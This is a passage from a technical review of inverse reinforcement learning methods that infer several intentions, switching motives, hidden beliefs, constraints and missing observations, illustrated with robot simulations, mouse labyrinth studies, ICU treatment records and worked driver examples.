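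Next, the method links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the network has disconnected parts, each part is a group. Otherwise, a standard algorithm looks for densely linked communities, and the method keeps the settings for which small adjustments change the groups least. It also adjusts the links according to how strongly actions affect movement in each trajectory. Finally, it runs GAIL or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on each group separately.

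### Tests on five simulated robots

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its fingertip to one of six targets, and Pusher is a larger arm that pushes an object to one of six places. Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah each have three tasks: moving forward, moving backward and staying balanced. They trained one expert policy for each task and recorded 100 trajectories from each policy.

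The table compares CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL and with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that the researchers ran on the original trajectories before learning a reward for each group. Ess-InfoGAIL and k-means were given the true number of tasks. Grouping scores are adjusted Rand indices. Reward distance ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards match apart from scale and potential shaping. For CoMI-IRL and k-means, the table gives the distance for the better of the two reward-learning methods.

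| Robot | Grouping: CoMI-IRL | Grouping: Ess-InfoGAIL | Grouping: k-means | Distance: CoMI-IRL | Distance: Ess-InfoGAIL | Distance: k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Walker2d | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

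CoMI-IRL grouped trajectories at least as well as Ess-InfoGAIL on every robot, without being given the number of tasks or any labels. Ess-InfoGAIL did much worse when given the wrong number of tasks. On Hopper, its grouping score fell from 1.00 with three codes to 0.13 with twelve. Agents trained with CoMI-IRL also performed significantly closer to the experts on all five robots.

The reward distances are less favourable to CoMI-IRL. Except on Reacher, they don't differ significantly from those of k-means. On Walker2d, CoMI-IRL grouped trajectories far better than k-means, but the rewards it learned were hardly any closer to the true rewards. Part of its lead over Ess-InfoGAIL comes from the choice of reward learner. Ess-InfoGAIL depends on GAIL, and when CoMI-IRL also used GAIL on Hopper, its distance was 0.72, slightly worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.70.

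On Pusher and Hopper, CoMI-IRL sorted every trajectory correctly, but the rewards it learned were 0.34 and 0.56 away from the true ones. Perfect sorting still leaves the problem of inferring one reward for each group, which the courier's rides were not enough to solve.

The tests also provide little evidence about how well reward-first methods in general could group trajectories with enough computing power. Mone and colleagues tried a Bayesian method, but planning with a neural-network reward would have taken about 50 hours per round. They therefore ran a simpler version, which replaces planning with controllers that steer towards nearby subgoals. It grouped the trajectories no better than chance on four robots and only slightly better than chance on Walker2d.

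### Twelve groups for six goals

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups although the experts had only six rewards. Each target had two groups, one for each direction in which the elbow can bend. For the first target, the average elbow angles were −0.92 and +1.96 radians. An arm with two joints can usually reach the same point with the elbow bent either way, and the experts had evidently learned to use both.

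This split almost entirely explains the grouping score of 0.63. A method that never mixed up two targets but divided each set of 100 trajectories exactly in half would score 0.62. So CoMI-IRL sorted the trajectories by target almost perfectly and then divided them again by elbow.

Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery and an advantage of their approach, which finds structure that the researchers hadn't put in. That is reasonable for someone operating the arm, because one elbow position might hit a shelf. CoMI-IRL supplies a separate policy for each position, so the operator can choose another, whereas Ess-InfoGAIL usually learns only one position per target.

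The twelve groups are wrong as an inference about motives. There were six experts with one aim each, and their reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target, not on the elbow. CoMI-IRL learned twelve rewards, each of which penalised the other elbow position. This is why its reward distance on Reacher, 0.71, is worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62.

The researchers fixed most of the problem by combining the two rewards for each target, taking the higher value at every point. The distance then fell to 0.54, the best result on this robot. But combining the rewards requires someone to know that the target matters and the elbow doesn't. The trajectories differ in both, and no one can tell from the motion alone which the expert cared about.

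The same difficulty appears in a test where Mone and colleagues added new tasks after the initial training. CoMI-IRL again found twelve groups on Reacher, which they describe as the correct number. It also divided a task into several groups on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but they call this oversegmentation. In both cases the method separated trajectories that served the same reward. The researchers could interpret the Reacher groups because they knew how the arm worked and looked at its elbow.

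The paper defines a behavioural mode to include the strategy as well as the task, so its description is consistent with its own terms. It also suggests that future work look for groups that share a task, and cites earlier methods that split each reward into a task part and a strategy part. Splitting the rewards this way seems to model the Reacher experts better than using twelve unrelated rewards, although it still requires a way to decide which part a given difference belongs to.

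### One motion, two motives

Grouping trajectories by reward can identify a shared motive behind different movements, at least when the features are right. Suppose a driver on the far side of town wants to save time and will pay a toll worth up to eight minutes of her time. Her usual road looks nothing like route A, but the same reward weights can explain her trips and those of a driver on A. A method that compares their movements would have no basis for grouping them.

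Neither approach can separate two motives that produce the same motion. One of the six settled drivers on A might pay the toll because the road is quiet, while the other five are in a hurry. Their trips are identical, so any method that groups by motion keeps all six together. A mixture model could include a reward for speed and a reward for quiet, but if both make A certain, then

$$u_{i,\text{quiet}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{quiet}}}{\rho_{\text{quiet}}+\rho_{\text{speed}}}$$

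for every driver on A, including the five in a hurry. The responsibility repeats whatever shares the observer started with, however many trips she records. A complexity penalty would then remove one of the two intentions, since a single "always A" intention fits just as well.

In a milder case, from the puddle world, a path from the expert who ignored puddles could also have come from the expert who avoided them. After one round, the algorithm gave a probability of 0.3 that it came from the avoider. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues rightly treat that uncertainty as a success, because the path was ambiguous.

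With only one path, their likelihood method infers intent more readily. In another example, a single walker takes a short route that misses all the puddles. She might have missed them by chance, since many equally short routes lead to the goal. But if she didn't care about puddles, her probability would be spread over all those routes, so a reward that penalises puddles makes the observed one more probable. The method therefore infers that she avoided them on purpose.

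More walks from other starting points would test that conclusion if some of the short routes crossed puddles. For the driver who likes quiet, the observer needs a day when the fast road is noisy. If roadworks made A loud without slowing traffic, she might switch to B while the other five drivers stayed on A. The data would then support assigning her a separate intention in the mixture model.

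## Models in which intentions change within a trajectory

A mixture model gives each driver, or each trajectory, one intention from start to finish. That is a poor description of a mouse that spends seven hours in a maze alternating between drinking, exploring and resting. A single reward for the whole recording has to make the water, the dead ends and the way out attractive at once. Suppose the mouse turns towards the water 90% of the time when it is thirsty and 50% of the time when it is exploring, and is in each state at half the junctions. One reward would predict about 70% at every junction, which is too low when the mouse is thirsty and too high when it is exploring. Adding intentions to the mixture doesn't help if every recording contains the same blend. Cutting the recordings into shorter pieces would help, but only if the observer knew where to cut.

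### A hidden intention at every step

A switching model lets the intention change from one step to the next. The intention at step t, z_t, follows a Markov chain, moving from intention j to intention k with probability Λ_jk. Each intention has its own reward function, and when the intention is k, the agent chooses its action from the policy for that reward, π_k. In some versions Λ also depends on the state, so a mouse can be more likely to stop seeking water once it has reached the port.

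These models usually compute each policy as if its reward function would never change. For example, a thirsty mouse in the model does not take into account that it will soon be tired.

The observer fits the model by expectation-maximisation, as with mixtures, but now needs the probability of each intention at each step. Three intentions over 500 steps allow 3⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to list. Two passes through the trajectory give the same answer. The forward pass collects the evidence up to step t, and the backward pass collects the evidence after it:

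$$\alpha_t(k)=\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_j \alpha_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{jk},\qquad \beta_t(k)=\sum_j \Lambda_{kj}\,\pi_j(a_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(j)$$

The forward pass starts from the initial share of each intention times the probability of the first action, and the backward pass starts from 1 at the last step. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the responsibility of intention k for step t:

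$$w_t(k)=\frac{\alpha_t(k)\,\beta_t(k)}{\sum_j \alpha_t(j)\,\beta_t(j)}$$

The maximisation step refits each reward k to every step in the data, weighting step t by w_t(k). It also sets Λ_jk to the expected number of moves from j to k, divided by the expected number of all moves from j.

In this example, the mouse is again either thirsty or exploring, with the turning probabilities above. Each intention persists from one junction to the next with probability 0.9, and both are equally likely at the start. The table shows what the model infers about the mouse's intention at its third turn, which is towards the water in every row.

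| First two turns | Next two turns | Probability that the mouse was thirsty at the third turn |
|---|---|---|
| Towards, towards | Not yet seen | 80% |
| Away, away | Not yet seen | 24% |
| Away, away | Towards, towards | 41% |
| Away, away | Away, away | 5% |

When a mouse turns towards the water for the third time in a row, it looks as if it is still seeking water. After two turns away, the same turn looks like exploration that happened to lead that way, unless the mouse keeps heading for the water afterwards. These inferences assume that intentions persist. If the mouse were as likely to switch intentions as to keep the same one, the probability would be 64% in all four rows.

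### What may trigger a switch

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) addresses a question that Ng and Russell had left open: whether different rewards could explain an agent's behaviour in different places when no single reward can. In the paper's model, the chance of switching between rewards is a logistic function of features of the current state, such as a barrier or the speed of traffic. The model can therefore make predictions for places the agent never visited. In a simulated grid, it accurately estimated the chance of switching at one of the barriers even without the trajectories that passed it.

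They also fitted two rewards to 59 taxi trips in Singapore that shared an origin and a destination, on a network of 193 road segments. One reward favoured driving straight to the destination, and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers on the detour tended to continue it at low speed and abandon it at high speed. When the researchers fitted a third reward, it was similar to one of the first two. The switching model had a higher likelihood than a mixture with one intention per trip, but they scored both on all 59 trips, including those they had used for fitting, which favours the more flexible model. The detour reward puts large weights on Depot Road and Jalan Bukit Merah, so it mostly describes where the taxis went and explains little about why.

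*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses the plain Markov chain, in which switching doesn't depend on the state. Its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, finds each reward by solving a set of linear equations based on the estimated action probabilities. The reward can take any value for each state and action, and as the courier's rides showed, a reward this flexible can reproduce any policy. Good predictions from the method are therefore evidence that an animal alternates between policies, but they don't show that the inferred rewards are correct.

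*Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning for characterizing animal behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) instead treats motives as drifting, with the reward modeled as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps" whose weights vary over time. Zhu and colleagues found that sudden switches predicted mouse behavior better than smooth drift, but the models they compared also differed in how they fitted the reward. In a simulated grid, their method performed better even with only one intention, so some of its advantage did not come from switching.

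A Markov chain also doesn't track how long an intention has lasted, so it is poorly suited to thirst or fatigue. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that adds memory in two places. Switching depends on the animal's current location, and the reward can depend on its recent locations as well as the present one. The second addition requires much more computation, because a maze with 127 locations has 127² = 16,129 ordered pairs of them, and the number of possible sequences grows by another factor of 127 with every further step of memory.

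Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which summarises the trajectory so far and assigns a weight to each intention. They tested it on a simulated agent whose probability of giving up on its goal rises by 15 percentage points at each barrier, a pattern a Markov chain can't represent. For the "abandon" policy, the new method's error in estimating the policy's value was 5.60, against 6.12 with a Markov chain and 6.74 with a single reward. For the "goal" policy, the single reward had the lowest error, 2.06 against 2.40 for the new method, although they write in the text that the new method had the lowest error for both policies.

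### Mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have tested all four methods that followed Nguyen's on the same mice. Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues let the mice move freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten mice were short of water and could get it at a single port, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had no water restriction. The table covers the three methods that use separate intentions and also includes a task with two water spouts.

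| Animals and task | Study | Intentions | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-restricted mice, labyrinth | Zhu and colleagues | Thirsty, tired | Bayesian information criterion |
| Unrestricted mice, labyrinth | Zhu and colleagues | Exploring, tired | Bayesian information criterion |
| Water-restricted mice, labyrinth | Ke and colleagues | Water, home, explore | Best fit among two to five |
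| Water-restricted mice, labyrinth | Sheng and colleagues | Water, home, explore | Known events in the task, and comparison with SWIRL |
| Nine mice, two spouts | Zhu and colleagues | Exploitation, disengaged, exploration | Ease of interpretation, since the criterion allowed two or three |

Models with several intentions predict the mice's moves better than a model with one. On recordings kept out of the fitting, Sheng and colleagues report an average log-likelihood per move of −0.87 with a single reward, −0.73 with SWIRL and −0.65 with their own method and three intentions. These correspond to probabilities of 42%, 48% and 52% for a typical move. The last gain is hard to interpret because their network takes the current action as an input when it assigns weights to the intentions, so it can give more weight to whichever intention fits the move that the model is supposed to predict.

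The best independent evidence for the labels is that the experimenters controlled the water. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, and a policy that led straight to the port appeared only in the group that was short of water. That policy dominated early in the trajectories, and then one that led back to the entrance replaced it, as you would expect if the mice had drunk enough. But nobody measured how thirsty a mouse was from moment to moment. The evidence for "tired" is weaker still, because the mice simply went to the entrance and stayed there. Ke and colleagues call a similar policy "home", and the movements don't show whether the mouse wanted to rest or to be at the entrance for some other reason.

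SWIRL received no information about where the water or the entrance was, yet visits to the port consistently came near the end of stretches labelled "water". The version with memory in both places gave longer and more sensible stretches than the versions without. In its reward map for exploring, a mouse already at the port gets 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. Ke and colleagues connect this with the 90-second limit, which seems right. If so, the mouse need not enjoy leaving. The port has stopped giving water, and because the model's states don't include the port's timer, the reward has to account for the timer's effect.

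### Spouts and an empty arena

In the two-spout task, only one spout gives water, and the correct side switches once the mouse is doing well. Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the mouse's last three choices and their results. Under the first intention, the mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. Under the second, it stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure. Under the third, it switched sides regardless of the result. The mouse chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time under the three intentions, respectively.

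These look more like three strategies for getting water than different goals. A thirsty mouse could use all of them within an hour, depending on how sure it was about the current side. The differences in accuracy don't validate the labels either, because the model inferred the labels from the same choices.

Dopamine recordings allow inferred rewards to be checked against evidence other than behaviour. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice that wandered an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine in part of the striatum, a brain region involved in reward and movement. The states were short units of behaviour such as grooming or sniffing, and the data consisted of 159 trajectories of 300 units each. In two of the intentions, the inferred reward correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48. Ke and colleagues highlight these two, and the other intentions matched less well. *Distributional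 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which models the reward as a probability distribution, reports a correlation of about 0.3 for its average reward on data from the same experiment. Something in the behaviour seems to track dopamine, but a moderate correlation in selected intentions is weak evidence that the animal had switched motives.

Adding memory to the reward made SWIRL's predictions worse in the arena. Ke and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had merged repeated units, which distorted the timing, but they also take it as a sign that the behaviour has no long memory. Either explanation would fit the result. SWIRL predicted better than a standard switching model with hidden states but no rewards, which makes it more plausible that rewards help describe the behaviour.

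### Plans with parts

A change in behaviour can also be the next step in a plan. Someone who drives to a petrol station and then to the airport has a *subgoal*, getting petrol, that serves her goal of catching a plane. A switching model could represent this as a motive for petrol followed by a motive for flying, and could still predict her behaviour well, even though she wanted to catch the plane the whole time.

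In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) treat the parts of a plan as shortcuts in the agent's planning. They contrast this with a 2016 model by Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, in which goals have subgoals. The shortcuts are *options*, ready-made routines such as "go to the station". An option consists of a policy, a set of states where the agent can start it, and a probability of stopping in each state. The agent has one reward and chooses among options and single actions by applying the exponential rule to the value of starting each one.

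The observer sees only the actions, and a drive north could be one routine or a series of separate decisions. Calculating the likelihood therefore means summing the probabilities of every sequence of options that could have produced the recorded path. A path of ten steps can be cut into consecutive pieces in 512 ways, and each piece might match several options. Cundy and Filan acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially.

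Their first test used a simulated taxi driver on a 5 × 5 grid. She lost one point for every move, except moves into up to five unknown squares, which the observer had to identify. Her routines were useful but not quite optimal. For instance, she might reach a landmark by following her usual route to her workplace next door and going on from there. An ordinary Bayesian method, which modeled her as choosing one move at a time, treated such detours as evidence about which squares she liked. As it was given more trips, the probability it assigned to her true reward fell. A method that was given her routines continued to assign the true reward a high probability. Even when the only information it had about her routines was that there were up to three, each leading to one of 16 squares, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for the ordinary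 method.

The second test used people whose goals were known, so the inferred goals could be checked directly, unlike in the tests on mice. In the online game Wikispeedia, players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach an assigned target article by clicking links. Given the first part of a player's path, the model had to distinguish the real target from a random article equally far away. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Adding routines for reaching well-known pages, such as "United States" or "Europe", raised accuracy modestly, from 62% to 66%, and about 150 routines fitted best. An earlier method with hand-built features still did better.

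### Telling a change of motive from a change of behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues introduce their model with the example of a driver taking the highway to lunch. When an electronic toll comes into effect, she may switch to another route. They describe this as a change of intention, but she may have wanted a quick and cheap trip all along, in which case only the price changed.

A sufficiently flexible switching model can describe almost any behaviour as switching between intentions. For the courier who takes the red tram 80% of the time, the model could include one intention under which she always takes the red tram and another under which she always takes the blue one. If she adopts the first with probability 0.8 before each ride, the model reproduces her rides exactly, and it attributes a change of motive to her every time she changes trams. If switching can depend on the state, the same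 construction works for any policy, with one intention for each action.

A penalty for complexity would reject the courier's extra intention, since a single reward fits her rides equally well. The penalty is less effective when behaviour really does come in runs. For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood that keeps rising after three intentions, to −0.52 with six. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, it rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off. The researchers stopped at four, which they could label as approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, because further intentions corresponded to brief adjustments of the gripper. Those four are also parts of one task, and someone moving a cup to a shelf would go through most of them without changing her mind.

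Favouring intentions that persist removes the rapid switching. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier models with no fixed number of intentions tended to create redundant ones and switch rapidly between them, until a "sticky" version favoured staying with the current intention. In their labyrinth analysis, Sheng and colleagues penalise abrupt changes. In both cases the researchers' settings partly determine how long each inferred intention lasts, so long stretches alone are weak evidence that the animal's motives were stable.

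It helps more to define each intention so that the data could contradict it. If all the mice share the same few rewards, a new motive can't be added to explain each odd turn. If a reward depends only on location, a mouse that wants the port has to head for it from every part of the maze. Tying switches to recorded events, such as a drink, rules out explanations in which the motive changes whenever the behaviour does. These restrictions don't rule out other causes that last as long as a motive would, including a false belief about where the water is.

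An experiment could go further in testing whether the "thirsty" intention tracks thirst. Researchers could fit one set of rewards to both groups of mice, hold those rewards fixed, and let some of the restricted mice drink before entering the labyrinth. If the intention tracks thirst, those mice should spend much less time in it from the first minute. If it reflects what the mice have learned about the maze, drinking beforehand should make little difference.

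## Beliefs, constraints and missing observations as hidden causes

So far, the agent and the observer have mostly had the same beliefs about the world, such as which roads are open, where the trams go and what each action leads to. When their beliefs differ, an agent can plan well and still behave in ways that seem odd to the observer. A method that can adjust only the reward will fit the odd behavior as a preference.

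### A closed road or a hated toll

Suppose an eleventh driver makes ten trips to the town centre, eight on route B and two on route C. She may have the usual weights, −2.20 for every ten minutes and −1.50 for the toll, and it may be chance that she never took route A. She may have the same weights but wrongly think that A is closed. Or she may know that A is open but hate tolls, with a toll weight of −6, which makes the toll as bad as 27 minutes of driving.

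To compare these explanations, the observer treats the driver's belief b as a latent variable. If b stays the same throughout her trips D, their probability is

$$P(D\mid\theta)=\sum_b P(b)\prod_{\tau\in D}P(\tau\mid\theta,b),\qquad P(\tau\mid\theta,b)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z_b(\theta)}$$

where Z_b adds up only the routes that she believes are open, and every other route has probability zero.

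| Explanation | A | B | C | Probability of her ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weights, knows A is open | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.0000007 |
| Usual weights, thinks A is closed | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.0063 |
| Hates tolls, knows A is open | 1.6% | 73.8% | 24.6% | 0.0053 |

Her trips are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they barely help to tell whether she falsely believes A is closed or hates tolls, so the answer depends on what the observer assumed beforehand. If 2% of drivers think A is closed and 10% hate tolls this much, the probability that she is mistaken about the road is 19%. If those percentages are swapped, it is 86%. More trips would separate the two explanations only slowly, because even a driver who hates tolls takes A about once in 60 trips.

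Changing the circumstances would distinguish the two drivers faster. If the council abolished the toll, the driver who hates tolls would take A on 87% of her trips, while the driver who thinks A is closed would still avoid it. A sign saying that A is open would lead the mistaken driver to take it 60% of the time and would not affect the other driver's choices.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

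Beliefs usually change as people look around. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled this with a hungry student leaving his office. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit a campus that has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although it isn't on campus that day.

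Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state and plans with a probability for each possibility. Write b_t(y) for the student's degree of belief at time t that the trucks are in arrangement y. When he is at x_t and sees o_t, he updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(y)\propto P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\,b_{t-1}(y)$$

He then chooses a step by the exponential rule, using values that depend on both his belief and his reward for each truck. The observer runs this model for many combinations of starting belief and reward, and weights each by how probable it makes the recorded path.

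Beliefs and desires trade off in this inference. Each step costs the student one point. Suppose that looking behind the building adds ten steps wherever he ends up eating, that p is his probability that the Mexican truck is there, and that r_M and r_K are his rewards for Mexican and Korean food. The detour is worth making if

$$p\,(r_M-r_K)>10$$

A student who is 90% sure the Mexican truck is there needs to value Mexican food only about 11 points more than Korean, while one who thinks the chance is 10% must value it more than 100 points more. We can't tell from the detour alone whether he has a mild preference and is confident the truck is there, or has a strong preference and thinks the truck is unlikely to be there. Watching him on a day when he can see both trucks would help, because we would then know p.

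Baker and his co-authors showed 78 short animations of such students to 17 people and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The participants rated how much each student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot. The full model matched their ratings substantially better than a version in which the student knows where every truck is, and better than one in which his belief never changes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the work and again found a close match. Both studies are evidence about how people attribute beliefs, but they can't show that the attributions are right, because the students were shapes on a screen and had no beliefs to check.

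The observer also has to list the possible beliefs in advance, which is easy with three trucks and two parking spots. Some recent systems use language models to propose the list. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a task much like the closed road, in which the system must infer both which food somebody prefers and whether she believes an unseen restaurant is open. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of which mental variables to include in the model.

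### Being wrong about how the world works

The student was wrong about what stood behind a building, but an agent can also be wrong about how its world works. An animal that keeps checking an empty feeder may overestimate how fast it refills, or may hardly mind the walk. Inverse rational control treats the agent as optimal according to its own model, which may be false, and infers that model and the rewards together. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) contrasts this with inverse optimal control, which assumes the reward and infers only the dynamics.

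The method has worked best where researchers could check the answer. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) applied it to simulated agents in a task that neuroscientists use, catching fireflies in virtual reality. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* used a related approach on rats choosing between two options whose chances of reward changed without warning. The approach estimated how likely each rat thought a reward was, and how confident and curious the rat was. The researchers had first recovered these quantities correctly from a simulated agent, but they could not check the estimates for the rats against true values.

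We cannot infer both an agent's reward and its beliefs if the reward can take any value for each state and action. The formula that gave the courier's possible rewards works for any transitions she might believe in, so for every belief about where the trams go, some reward fits her rides exactly. Even if the reward depends only on the stop, there are two explanations for why she takes the red tram 80% of the time. She may like the centre and know the routes, or she may like the suburb just as much and think the red tram goes there.

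A real courier would discover her mistake at the end of her first ride, so a model with belief updating soon rules out the second explanation. But a driver who never takes a road won't discover that her belief about it is false.

### Roads that nobody takes

If drivers never use a road, they may dislike it or it may be closed. A model can treat a real closure in the same way as one that the driver only imagines, by leaving the closed road out of Z. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) combines such constraints with a mixture model in which all the agents face the same constraints but have different rewards. The algorithm uses expectation-maximisation to sort trajectories and refit rewards. It then tests a ban on each unvisited state, keeps the ban that raises the likelihood most, and stops adding bans when the gain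 falls below a threshold.

The threshold matters because forbidding an unvisited state can never lower the likelihood. The exponentials of the recorded trajectories don't change, and Z either shrinks or stays the same. Suppose the town has a free fourth road, D, which takes 45 minutes. With the usual weights, each trip has a 1.1% probability of using D, so about a third of samples of 100 trips would contain no trips on D even if it were open. For those samples, treating D as closed raises the log-likelihood by 1.1. An observer with a threshold of 1 would wrongly conclude that D is closed rather than slow.

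Shah and colleagues ran into this problem in a test on a 6 × 6 grid with impassable water. One simulated expert liked grass and another liked rocks, and the algorithm received ten trajectories from each, unlabelled and shuffled. It correctly marked the water as forbidden but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. Using experts with different aims should reduce such errors, because a tile that is out of the way for one may be on the other's best route.

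Even when experts have different aims, their shared avoidance could come from either a ban or a shared dislike. Two experts who hated getting wet could have produced the same 20 trajectories. To tell the difference, the observer needs a case where avoiding the water would mean giving up a great deal. If the only dry route disappears, for example, an expert who dislikes water may wade through it, which a hard constraint would rule out. Tran and colleagues describe the joint recovery of rewards and constraints as weakly identified, and suggest drawing on regulations, people's own statements of what was available to them, several tasks, or negative examples.

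Their example of staying at home has the same difficulty. They point out that an inferred preference for being at home may instead reflect childcare, a lack of usable transport, or activities missing from the record. If a parent's phone stays at home every evening, a model that omits constraints gives evenings at home a high reward and predicts that neither a late bus nor a babysitter would change much. That prediction is wrong if the parent stays in to look after a child, because a babysitter would let them go out, or if they have no way home after eight, because a late bus would.

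Tran and colleagues would include remaining commitments and available vehicles in the state, so that the reward doesn't have to account for them. The modeller must still decide whether a commitment such as childcare belongs in the state or the reward, because a parent who looks after a child also wants the child to be safe.

### What the agent knew and the record omits

Some records are missing part of what people did. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, directly calculate the likelihood of incomplete trajectories, such as GPS traces that break off and resume. Other records show every action but leave out something the agent knew when she acted.

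Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the maximum-entropy model assigns B a reward log 3 (about 1.1 points) higher than A for every patient and treats a quarter of the decisions as lapses, even though the doctors made no mistakes. Someone who trusts the dataset might attribute those decisions to lapses, while someone who trusts the doctors might attribute them to missing information. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are close to optimal and ask how much information would have to be missing from the dataset for that to be true.

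They measure it by the smallest change to the reward that makes the recorded actions look optimal. For trajectory n, the reward is

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)z_{n,k,a}$$

Here x is the recorded observation and r̄ is the reward that all trajectories share. Each μ_k is a point in observation space, and z_{n,k,a} raises or lowers the reward of action a near that point, in trajectory n only. The algorithm first fits r̄ with every z set to zero, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It then freezes r̄ and fits the z values, with a penalty on their size. Because r̄ is frozen, the z values can account only for what the shared reward could not.

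In simulated navigation tasks, the average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one such fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent facts determined two turns. The measure therefore depended on the amount of hidden information and not just on the number of decisions it affected.

The researchers then used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows how often the model, given different parts of the record, made the same choice as the clinicians.

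| Information available to the model | Match, ordinary method | Match, with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The last column is the most informative. Weakly predictive measurements barely changed the size of the adjustments, while the full set reduced it by more than half. This is what we would expect if the size reflects missing information that matters to the decision. Benac and colleagues suggest that clinicians also used information that isn't in the database, such as what they saw at the bedside.

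The match of about 90% is measured on the same decisions the algorithm was fitted to, so it doesn't show how well the algorithm would predict what clinicians would do with a new patient. With 30 locations and four actions, each stay also has 120 adjustable numbers for about 59 hourly decisions, which makes a close match easier to get, although the penalty keeps many of those numbers near zero.

The formula also gives each stay its own reward function, as a mixture model does when it assigns different intentions. Two doctors could produce the remaining 5.6 by differing only in their information or only in their aims. Benac and colleagues attribute it to missing information because they assume a shared reward, and the treatment records alone are not enough to test that assumption.

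### Concepts the agent does not use

An agent may see everything the observer sees and still divide it into different concepts. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine someone standing in a bike lane. This person seems to want a bicycle to hit her if the observer assumes that she knows what the lane is. Rane and colleagues therefore infer the reward together with the agent's *construal*, the simplified version of the problem that the agent plans with.

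They tested this in mazes built from solid-looking blocks, some of which had notches, slightly lighter squares that a person could walk through. Four simulated walkers each crossed three mazes. Each preferred either a pink or a yellow goal, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches. It reached pink in one maze but went to yellow in the other two, where pink could be reached only through notches. A method that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

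One hundred people then watched the same walks and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and whether she preferred pink. In the hardest case, 70% were right about the preference, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. Their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the reward-only method, although these figures rest on just four walkers. The instructions had warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they are told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

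Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring construals:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

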